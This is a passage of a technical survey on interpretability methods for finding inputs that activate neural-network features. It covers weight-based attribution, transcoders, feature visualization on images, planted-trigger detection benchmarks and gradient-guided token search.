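The first part, w · e, depends only on the token's embedding e, so we can compute it for every token in the vocabulary with one matrix multiplication and sort the results. The top tokens contribute most directly to the feature, and finding them requires no dataset or run of the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, call this de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames.

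The same calculation also works for earlier tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a transformed version of that token's state to the current one. Passing w backwards through a head's transformation and then multiplying it with the embeddings ranks tokens by how much they would contribute if the head attended to them. Placing a token from this list before one from the first list gives a short text to try.

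All this requires a direction in the same space as the embeddings. An SAE latent trained on the output of an MLP lacks one, because the MLP comes in between and is not linear. A local linear approximation gets around this. One runs the model on a text that activates the latent and computes

w_in = ∇_h (w · MLP(h))

which is the gradient of the latent's dot product with respect to the state h entering the MLP. For small changes around that text, w_in acts like an encoder direction, so it can rank the vocabulary.

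This ranking can reveal inputs that the top examples miss. For one latent in a one-layer language model, the top examples contain an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, a common token in computer code. That token ranked first, but the top tokens also included the Hindi letter ह, which nothing in the top examples had suggested. In a test prompt, the latent's dot product was also elevated at ह, though less than at the code token. A dot product is weaker evidence than a raw activation.

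Other results are less encouraging. For a latent in the same model that responds to "is" after "it", one attention head's ranking had odd fragments such as "stitial" and "undes" at the top. These fragments do help, since the latent's activation was 1.52 on "stitial it is" and 1.63 on "undes it is", compared with 1.39 on "then it is". But a comma before "it is" gave 1.73, even though punctuation was far from the top of that head's ranking. For another latent, the highest-ranked context token was "Illustration", which had no apparent effect in the first prompts tried.

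The approximation also varies with the text used to compute it. For a latent in a two-layer model, the directions computed from 24 strongly activating texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with one another, where 1 means identical directions. Their average similarity to the directions from 24 weakly activating or inactive texts was 0.11. Averaging over strongly activating texts gives a fairly stable direction, but it describes the latent's behaviour near those texts, which is a drawback when the aim is to find inputs unlike them.

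### Transcoders and the blind case studies

Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the approximation by learning a different kind of feature. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The contribution of feature i in an earlier layer to feature j in a later one is then

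z_i × (d_i · w_j)

where z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and w_j is the encoder vector of feature j. Only z_i depends on the text. For example, if the dot product is 1.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, it contributes 6 to the later feature's sum. The dot product comes from the weights alone, so one can list the features with the strongest connections to a given feature, look up the tokens that contribute most to each, and combine them into candidates.

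To test how much they could learn in this way, Dunefsky and colleagues did nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They could use the weights freely and calculate activations and contributions on dataset texts, but they could not read the texts. This prevented them from deciding what a feature meant and then looking for calculations that agreed.

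For feature 355, they began with the 37th token of a text, where the feature's activation was 11.91. Contributions at that token came from first-layer features whose top-ranked tokens were forms of the semicolon. The token before it contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966, the one before that through a feature for surnames, and an earlier one through a feature for opening brackets. They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons between academic citations in brackets. A second text gave a similar pattern, with a contribution from a feature whose top tokens included "Retrieved" and "Springer".

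They then looked at the feature's top examples, which did include semicolons in citations. The first text they had analysed contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This is a good result for attribution, but it only tests whether the method can recover what the top examples show. The texts came from those examples, and the check consisted of reading them. A stronger test would run the model on newly written citations and on semicolons in other kinds of brackets. The studies were also not fully blind, because first-layer features often correspond to single tokens, and knowing which ones are active reveals much of the text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore made six of the studies stricter by forbidding any information about which first-layer features were active. They acknowledge that a few case studies are limited evidence.

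Their work on how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year is another test of the weights. They ran the model on all 100 prompts of this form and picked the transcoder features in the eleventh layer whose activations varied most. They then used only weights to trace these features back through one attention head to the first layer. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens there, though they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Tracing through the weights therefore found the right kind of context token, at least for features already known to matter for the task.

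### WeightLens and CircuitLens

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of analysis and adds a check on every candidate. Its first method, WeightLens, applies to transcoder features and goes through the network layer by layer. For each feature, it ranks the vocabulary and selects tokens that score at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model. It also takes the verified tokens of strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

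A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to forms of the word "all" shows why both sources are necessary. The vocabulary ranking for this feature put "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" at the top, and none of them activated it. However, the feature receives a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature, for which the ranking correctly gave "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", this connection contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, and the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91. The same embedding contributed 60.67 to the layer 18 feature.

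The check removes many bad candidates, but it can also remove good ones. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws charts with the matplotlib library. WeightLens found that the token "receptor" also activates this feature, and strongly activating texts in the dataset often contain that token. But it nearly missed the connection to charts. An earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to this one, but WeightLens dropped those words because none of them activated the feature when given alone. They evidently needed the surrounding code. Testing each candidate in several kinds of context would reduce such losses but take more runs.

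WeightLens found at least one verified token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond only in particular contexts.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared the WeightLens descriptions with two sets based on strongly activating texts. One set came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their examples. They measured clarity by having a language model write texts from each description. Clarity is high if these texts activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary text does. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, clarity was 0.80 for WeightLens, 0.58 for Neuronpedia and 0.62 for the other set. WeightLens scored highest in all ten layers for which they list results.

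A second score, purity, measures whether the feature is active mainly on texts that fit the description, similar to selectivity. WeightLens had the lowest purity in each of those layers, with 0.29 in layer 10 against 0.54 and 0.55. The tokens it finds are real triggers, but often not the only ones. The comparison covers only features that WeightLens could describe, which are probably the easier ones. For the features it could not describe, the descriptions from activating texts also tended to be poor.

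The second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It starts from dataset texts, so its main use is to show what those texts have in common. For each feature, it samples 100 texts across the full range of activations. In each text, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed most to the activation through attention and hides the rest. It then groups texts in which similar parts of the network were responsible for the activation, and a language model describes each group.

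Contributing tokens can reveal a pattern that is hard to see from the activating tokens. For example, a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B activated on nouns with no clear theme. The contributing tokens showed that the text had already mentioned each thing, or had marked it with words such as "the", "this" or "latter". The feature seems to respond to references to something already introduced. One could test this with new texts that mention a noun for the first or second time but are otherwise as similar as possible.

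CircuitLens improved clarity in the first layer to 0.80, from 0.49 for descriptions based on the strongest texts alone, using texts from the same 2.3 billion tokens. In layer 12, clarity was low for both, at 0.27 and 0.17. With a smaller sample of 24 million tokens, the first-layer score fell to 0.59, so the choice of dataset still matters. The method takes around 29 seconds of GPU time per feature, after a one-off pass over the dataset.

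The number of groups is not a reliable count of a feature's meanings. Features in layer 7 had 4.5 groups on average, compared with 1.05 in the first layer, and some layer 7 features were clearly polysemantic. But for a feature that responds to colour words, especially for clothing, one setting of the grouping program put white clothes in one group and black or green containers in another, while a slightly looser setting combined them. The separate groups still help find varied candidates, because each can serve as a starting point for new texts.

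### From outputs to inputs

A feature's effect on the model's output can also suggest inputs that activate it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two methods to find the tokens that a feature makes more likely. The quicker method applies the model's final normalization to the feature's decoder vector, then multiplies the result by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The other method fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns the tokens into a description.

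To test such a description, the researchers have a second language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They run the model being studied on all ten and take the highest activation in each. The description passes if the average for the first five is higher. This test is lenient because any difference is enough, so a description could pass even if every activation were far below the dataset maximum.

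Even so, descriptions from top examples generally did better on it than descriptions from outputs, across thousands of SAE latents and neurons in Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1. This is unsurprising, since a feature's causes and effects need not resemble each other. One feature in their work is active on text about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "bidding war" or "trade war", so sentences about battles might not activate it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "on" and promotes "the basis of". Someone who knew only the promoted words would have to guess that the trigger comes just before them.

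A latent that has never activated in the dataset has no top examples, but it still has a decoder vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that they used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activate latents in Gemma 2 SAEs previously thought dead. This supports the earlier caution about calling a latent dead based on a limited sample. A single raw activation above zero refutes the claim that the latent never activates, even if the description that led to the input is inaccurate.

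Showing that the description was right takes more evidence. The activation ratio is undefined for such a latent, because its highest activation in the dataset is zero. A better test compares the texts written from its description with the same number of random texts, or with texts written from another latent's description. If these other texts activate the latent just as often, the output tokens did not help, and the latent only needed a larger sample. If only the texts written from its own description activate it, controlled edits can then show which part of them is responsible.

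### Where attribution goes wrong

Thresholds make attribution inaccurate whenever a change is large enough to switch a feature on or off. The invented JumpReLU latent from earlier has a bias of −12 and a threshold of 5, so a dot product of 18 gives an activation of 6. If a token contributes 2 to the dot product, gradient times input predicts an activation of 4 without it, but the actual activation is zero because 4 is below the threshold. With TopK, the outcome also depends on the other latents, so attribution for one latent is not enough to determine whether a candidate will activate it.

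Attention is harder to account for because its weights change with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat these weights as fixed and calculate only what each token would contribute at its current weight. Suppose a head gives "harbour" a weight of 0.8 and would add 20 to a feature at a weight of 1, so "harbour" contributes 16. If "wharf" would add 25 at a weight of 1, the calculation predicts that replacing "harbour" with "wharf" would raise the contribution to 20. But if the head gives "wharf" a weight of only 0.1, it contributes 2.5, much less than "harbour" did.

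Similarly, for the one-layer latent that responds to a bracket and quotation mark, a single quotation mark ranked highly for one attention head but contributed little in an actual text, because the head attended more to a quotation mark followed by a colon. Attribution can also make attention look safe to ignore when it isn't. For a latent that responds to the "'t" in "doesn't", attention's total attributed contribution on one text was only 0.34, but replacing attention's output with that from a text on which the latent was inactive changed the activation by 1.12.

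Models also normalize the internal state before each attention or MLP block, which roughly means dividing it by its size. Ranking the vocabulary without this step favours tokens with large embeddings. For example, if the encoder direction is (1, 0.5) and two tokens have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 6), their dot products with the direction are 2 and 3, so the second token ranks first. Dividing each embedding by its length changes the dot products to 1 and 0.5, which reverses the order. In a real model, the size of the state also depends on what earlier layers have added, so no single correction works for every text.

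Including normalization in the gradient does not reliably solve this. For the latent that responds to "it is", the vocabulary ranking was sensible only when the calculation treated the size of the state as a constant. But the estimated contributions of attention and the embedding matched the effects of removing them only when the gradient included normalization. For other latents, the better choice was different.

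The last difficulty is overlap. If a network represents more things than it has neurons, their directions cannot all be at right angles, and some dot products between unrelated directions will be large by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and normally distributed scores, one or two tokens would exceed four standard deviations even if the feature were unrelated to all of them. WeightLens uses a looser threshold of three standard deviations for connections between features. In a transcoder with about 16,000 features, roughly 22 would pass it by chance, and a feature in layer 20 receives input from twenty earlier layers.

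Real and accidental connections therefore appear together. A feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. WeightLens removed the unrelated tokens by running the model on them. But if an accidental overlap is large enough to activate the feature, as the Hindi letter may have done, it is part of the feature's behaviour, even if it makes little sense.

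## Gradient ascent on images

Attribution uses the gradient to find which parts of an existing input matter. With images, researchers can also use the gradient to create an input that activates a feature, because pixels, unlike tokens, can change in small steps. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan et al., 2009) introduced this procedure as activation maximization, which many researchers now call feature visualization.

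### From noise to a pattern

Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They gave every pixel a random value between 0 and 1, ran the network, and computed the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to all the pixels. They then updated the image by

x ← x + η ∇f(x)

where η is a small number that sets the step size, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

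After each step, they also rescaled the image so that its size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) matched the average in the dataset. Without such a limit, the search might never end. Suppose a unit adds up two pixels with weights of 3 and 4. Among images of size 1, the best is (0.6, 0.8), the weights divided by 5, and it gives an activation of 5. At size 10 the best image gives 50, and the maximum keeps growing with size. In deeper layers no formula gives the best image, and the search may stop at a local peak, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

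They tried nine random starts per unit to see how much the starting point mattered. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. They also gave each unit's pattern to the other units, and the unit it was made for usually responded most strongly. The patterns were therefore fairly specific to their units, but this test doesn't show that the units are selective for their patterns, because a unit that also responds to something quite different would pass it.

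The choice of what to maximize matters more in larger networks. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and the values of one filter at all positions form a channel. Most images in *Feature Visualization* maximize a whole channel. For a class that the network can output, such as "ladybird", the paper maximizes the class's score rather than its probability, which is the exponential of the score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the classes' scores. If there are two classes and both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other class's score to −2 raises the probability of "ladybird" to 0.98 without adding any evidence of a ladybird.

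### Penalties and priors

On a photo classifier, plain gradient ascent usually produces an image full of fine noise that strongly activates the network. One likely cause is layers that skip positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the rest lie under one. The gradient tends to be larger where the positions overlap, so each step adds a faint checkerboard. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

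A noisy image of this sort would pass the check on raw activation, since the feature really does activate on it. But it tells us little about how the feature responds to photographs, so most methods look for

x* = argmax_x [ f(x) − R(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty that is larger for images less like photographs. This is how Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, state the problem. Some methods write R as an explicit formula, and others get a similar effect by changing the search procedure.

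A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Suppose a feature detects an edge between two pixels and has an activation of 10d, where d is the difference in their brightness. With a penalty of 10d², the search maximizes 10d − 10d² and stops at d = 0.5, where the activation is 5. An edge with full contrast, d = 1, would have given 10. Comparisons with dataset examples should use the raw activation of 5, not the penalized score of 2.5. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves edges, does slightly less damage.

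Another method is to randomly move, rotate or resize the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after such changes keep growing. Noise that depends on how the pixels line up with the filters loses much of its effect when it moves by one pixel, while a drawing of an eye keeps most of its effect. The usual recipe in *Feature Visualization* takes 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a size change of up to 5%, a rotation of up to five degrees and another small shift.

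The same recipe represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. This can still produce any image, but each step adds less fine noise relative to broad shapes. The images look better and emerge faster. It is unclear whether this only speeds up the search or also leads to different activation maxima.

Learned image generators restrict the search the most. A generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture, and the search changes z to maximize f(G(z)). The results can look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts activate the feature and which the generator added. If a generator nearly always puts dogs on grass, the grass will appear whether or not the feature responds to it. Top examples have the same problem when properties occur together. To test whether the grass matters, one still has to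 remove it and run the model again.

Much of the early progress came from combining restrictions on the image. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones that together produced more recognizable images. Weak restrictions produce images that the network would never receive in use, but strengthening them makes the search more like looking through the dataset.

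### More than one peak

One optimized image shows only one way of activating a feature. To find others, *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, it computes

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p)

where a_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. G_ij is large when channels i and j are active in the same places, so the table of these values describes the textures in an image without recording where they are. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables for each pair of images, and the search maximizes it together with the feature's activation.

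For one neuron, the single optimized image resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For another neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars, which is good evidence that it is polysemantic.

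The diversity term can also produce differences that have nothing to do with the feature. Unrelated eyes appeared in some images. For a neuron that responds to balls, the images did not separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls as a person might want. A new element in an image therefore only suggests that the feature responds to it, until someone runs the model with and without that element.

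Nguyen and colleagues get variety from the starting points instead. Starting from random noise adds little variety, since the nine starts in the 2009 experiments mostly led to the same result. For a neuron inside the network, they take the 1,000 most activating images out of 50,000 and record the activations of the neuron's layer on each. They compress these activations to two dimensions and group them into clusters, usually ten. They then average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start gradient ascent from each blurry average. For a class neuron, they use all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class.

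For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For the "bow tie" neuron, it produced separate images of a tie on a white background, people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. Some results activated another class more than the intended one. The network's top label was "custard apple" for one grocery image and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second in both cases.

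This method's clusters come from the dataset, so it finds different kinds of input only if the dataset already contains them. The diversity term can in principle find kinds that the dataset lacks, though it gives less natural images. As with the groups in CircuitLens, the number of clusters is not a count of the neuron's meanings.

Sets of different images can also show a unit's invariances, which are changes to the input that leave its response the same. For example, a unit may respond to stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall. A single optimized image can't reveal this because it shows the bands in only one position. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) used sets of images to measure invariances, and found this one much less common in the early and middle layers of the network ResNet-50 than in VGG-19, another network trained on the same task.

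### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extends the approach to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The method adjusts the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, applies random transformations, and takes 1,000 steps. A feature here is one number in the transformer's internal state, combined over all patches.

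Zhu and Cangelosi's images for the "ladybird" class had red and black spots in all four networks they tried. MobileNet, the smallest, produced clusters of repeated insects, while the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this diffuseness to the way the transformer combines information from the whole image, but the search may also work less well on transformers. Comparing the activations these images produce with those of the best dataset images would help to decide between the two explanations. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe a 2023 method by Fel and colleagues that keeps the strength of each of the waves that make up an image at the level found in natural images and changes only the waves' positions.

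For SAE latents in image models, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid gradient ascent on pixels altogether. They start from a real image, change the latent's contribution to the internal state, and turn the result back into a picture. For each patch where the latent is strongly active, the new state is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where h is the original state, z is the latent's activation and w is its decoder vector. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the latent's contribution, and 2 doubles it. A decoder trained separately then produces the picture. In one case, two latents had nearly identical top examples, but the edited pictures showed that one stood for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density.

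In one test, a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predicted which of two similar photographs activated a latent more. Adding the edited pictures to the top examples raised its accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points on three datasets of birds and cars. On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for one image model but fell from 74.7% to 71.4% for another. Adding dataset images with low activations helped more, raising accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 points on birds and cars. So the edited pictures contain some new information, but low-activating images are probably a better starting point for anyone with a dataset, because they are easier to get.

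The decoder is also a learned generator, so changes in the picture may partly reflect the decoder's training. Running the image model on the edited picture and measuring the latent's activation again would test whether the visible change affects that activation.

### What people learn from optimized images

If an optimized image shows what activates a feature, people who see it should be able to predict the feature's response to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of Inception V1, the network used in *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The other photograph activated it very little.

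Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images as references and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references, so the images clearly help. With natural photographs from the dataset, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with optimized images. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. When people saw just one reference image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for optimized images. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels selected for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

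Photographs have an advantage in this test because the images to be judged are also photographs, selected in the same way from the same dataset. For example, a photograph of a dog looks more like a photograph of another dog than like an optimized image of swirling fur. Borowski and colleagues reasonably chose natural images because in practice people mostly want to understand how a network responds to natural inputs. However, their result provides little evidence about inputs unlike any in the dataset, and finding those is the main reason to optimize an image.

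Several of the same researchers later tested whether optimized images are better at showing what causes activations, using the test with covered patches in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Each photograph appeared in two copies with squares over different places. Accuracy was 67% with optimized images and 60% with no references. Dataset photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch all gave almost the same accuracy as optimized images.

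A simple rule, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63% without any information about the channel. Participants who saw optimized images scored only about four points higher. The two researchers who designed the task scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

The squares were all the same size and often could not cover exactly the part of the image that mattered, which limited how well anyone could do. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. A test with more precise edits might give optimized images a larger advantage. Still, this is the kind of task where optimized images should help if they separate causes from coincidences, and they were no better than a handful of photographs.

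### Different routes to a high activation

An optimized image could be informative about a feature even if people have trouble interpreting it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, therefore studied the network's activations instead of people's responses. They made optimized images for the classes of Inception V1 and calculated, for every layer, how similar the network's activations on these images were to its activations on real photographs of the same class.

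They put the similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes:

score = (s_optimized − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

For example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3, and an optimized cat image has a correlation of 0.32 with the real cat photographs. The score is then 0.1.

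The score was near 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for an optimized cat image differed from those for real cats about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

This is good evidence that the images are not typical inputs, but the activations at the end are still real. Some of the difference is also expected, since a line drawing of a cat lacks the textures of a photograph and might also score poorly in early layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in the early layers but expect more similarity in the middle ones, where units respond to parts of objects. The comparison covers one network, one visualization method and only class neurons, which they chose because the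 correct answer is known. It is an open question whether the result holds for features inside the network, such as SAE latents.

They also found that optimized images generally produce much higher activations than any natural image, and that a classifier trained to distinguish optimized images from photographs was right 99.49% of the time. An activation ratio far above 1 is therefore normal for these images and is not by itself evidence of a new kind of trigger. Someone who controls a network's weights can also make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary images.

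### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also ask how much one could learn from a perfect search. Suppose we know the inputs that activate a feature most and least, and both activations, and we want to predict the activation f(x) for some other input x. Guessing halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting f(x) from this information can guarantee a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

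A feature with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Compare

f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b and g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both functions are lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0, and highest at (1, 1), where they equal 1, so a perfect search would return the same two images for both. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. These functions are much simpler than a neural network, and knowing in advance that the feature was a weighted sum would not have helped.

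A guarantee requires very restrictive assumptions, such as that the feature is constant or a linear function of a single number. If we know that a feature changes slowly enough as the input changes, we can predict whether its activation on a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum, but not the exact activation.

This worst-case result does not show that predictions usually fail for trained networks and ordinary photographs. The participants who were right 82% of the time with optimized images evidently learned something from them. Dataset examples have the same difficulty, because many different functions could share the same top examples. In the example, a single measurement at (1, 0) distinguishes f from g, and a controlled edit provides this kind of measurement. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore what a feature might do, but not to confirm it, and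 always combining them with other evidence such as dataset samples.

### Finding triggers that a dataset lacks

The studies with human participants tested them on natural photographs, so they could not measure what optimization adds beyond the dataset. Measuring this requires an unusual trigger that the researchers know about and the dataset doesn't contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 such triggers in ResNet-50, a photo classifier, by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images.

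Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. For example, a clownfish made the network classify the photograph as an albatross 93.3% of the time. Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin spread over the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects already present in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to classify the photograph as a cicada. These natural triggers worked only 31 to 43% of the time.

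A search through normal photographs for those that most activate the "albatross" neuron would find albatrosses and no clownfish. Casper and colleagues instead tried nine methods of constructing images, and kept the ten best of 100 images from each. For each method, 100 people saw the images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the results for six methods and for all nine together, averaged over each kind of trigger.

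| Method | Pasted pictures | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the class neuron, image as waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent on the class neuron, image drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent on internal neurons, image drawn by a small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
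| Patch from an image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Natural patches similar to generated ones | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Optimization can reveal triggers that examples from a clean dataset would not. With patches from an image generator, 93% of people identified the clownfish trigger, 98% the fork and 99% the sandwich. With gradient ascent on the class neuron, 97% identified a smiley face. But no method's average identification rate reached 50%, and none worked for style triggers.

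The first two rows have the same target in the same network and differ only in how the program represents the image. In the first row, it adjusts waves, much as *Feature Visualization* and Zhu and Cangelosi do, and people did no better than chance. In the second, it adjusts the weights of a small network that draws the image, and people identified about three times as many triggers. A failed search is thus weak evidence that a feature has no other triggers, because a search using a different representation might have found them.

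The third row matters more for individual features. Casper and colleagues visualized the ten internal neurons that contributed most to the class, but these images were less helpful than images for the class neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that many of these neurons also respond to other things. Visualizing SAE latents might work better, since SAEs are designed to give such patterns their own features, but this experiment did not include SAE latents.

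The benchmark is easier than a real search in some ways. Networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, and people chose from eight options instead of having to name the trigger. Ordinary photographs also contain forks and sandwiches, so a careful look at the network's mistakes on a large dataset might have revealed some of the natural triggers. The benchmark is harder in another way, because participants could not test their guesses. A researcher who suspected a clownfish could paste one into twenty photographs and see whether the network's answer changed.

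The method in the sixth row automates part of this. It generates an artificial patch that triggers the class, then looks for natural patches that produce a similar internal state, pastes them into other photographs, and keeps those that most often make the network misclassify the photograph. The patches it keeps show recognizable objects, and their effect on the network has been measured. On the natural triggers, the method scored 77%, nearly as high as the generated patches at 80%.

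## Gradient-guided token substitution in text

Unlike pixels, tokens cannot change in small steps, but their embeddings can because they are lists of real numbers. The first researchers to try activation maximization on text therefore optimized embeddings and then looked for matching words. This often failed, and later methods use the gradient only to choose which whole tokens to try next.

### From embeddings back to words

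Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, studied a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts what the picture looks like. They used gradient ascent on a text's embeddings to raise a neuron's activation, then replaced each optimized embedding with the closest real word. But the optimized embeddings were not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. The resulting words activated neurons less strongly than phrases found by an ordinary corpus search.

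This procedure does not favour real words, because the network accepts any list of numbers as an embedding. Even an optimized embedding close to that of a strongly activating word could lead to the wrong word. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, looked at a BERT neuron that activates strongly when the word "for" is at a certain place in a sentence. They tried words with similar embeddings in the same place, and none of the ones they list was among the thirty most activating words. There may also be no right word to find, since *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied activation maximization to BERT's embeddings and concluded that single neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

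A compromise is to optimize a blend of real tokens. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. If the list can contain fractions that add up to 1, the product is a blend of embeddings, and gradient ascent can adjust the fractions gradually.

A setting called the temperature controls how even the blend is. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, but 98%, 2% and almost nothing at a temperature of 0.25. The search lowers the temperature slowly until one token dominates at each position. Poerner and colleagues also added random noise to the scores, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Blending did better than corpus search with the noise but worse without it.

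One neuron raises the score of "race" as the next word. The five-word corpus phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45, while the optimized phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. (The misspelling comes from the network's vocabulary.) Poerner and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the corpus phrase did not suggest. However, the two horse words might account for the whole increase, so a phrase about motorbikes alone would be a better test.

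Bäuerle and Wexler used the same technique on BERT, with much less success. They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, but the search could not reliably match even that sentence's activation. To find out why, they limited the search to changing one word, so they could check the result by trying every word in the vocabulary. The best word was "hands", but the search gave it a very small share of the blend and ended up choosing among three word fragments that barely activated the neuron.

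Suppose, for example, that a feature's activation is the smaller of an embedding's two numbers, and the vocabulary consists of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.8). An even blend of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which gives an activation of 1. The token (0.8, 0.8) gives only 0.8, so gradient ascent removes it from the blend. When the temperature falls and the blend is reduced to a single token, either (2, 0) or (0, 2), the activation is zero.

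The technique can still work on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer and succeeded fairly well, especially in early layers. Matching a whole layer probably guides the search much more than raising a single activation does. Graham and colleagues describe early methods of this kind as partly successful on smaller language models.

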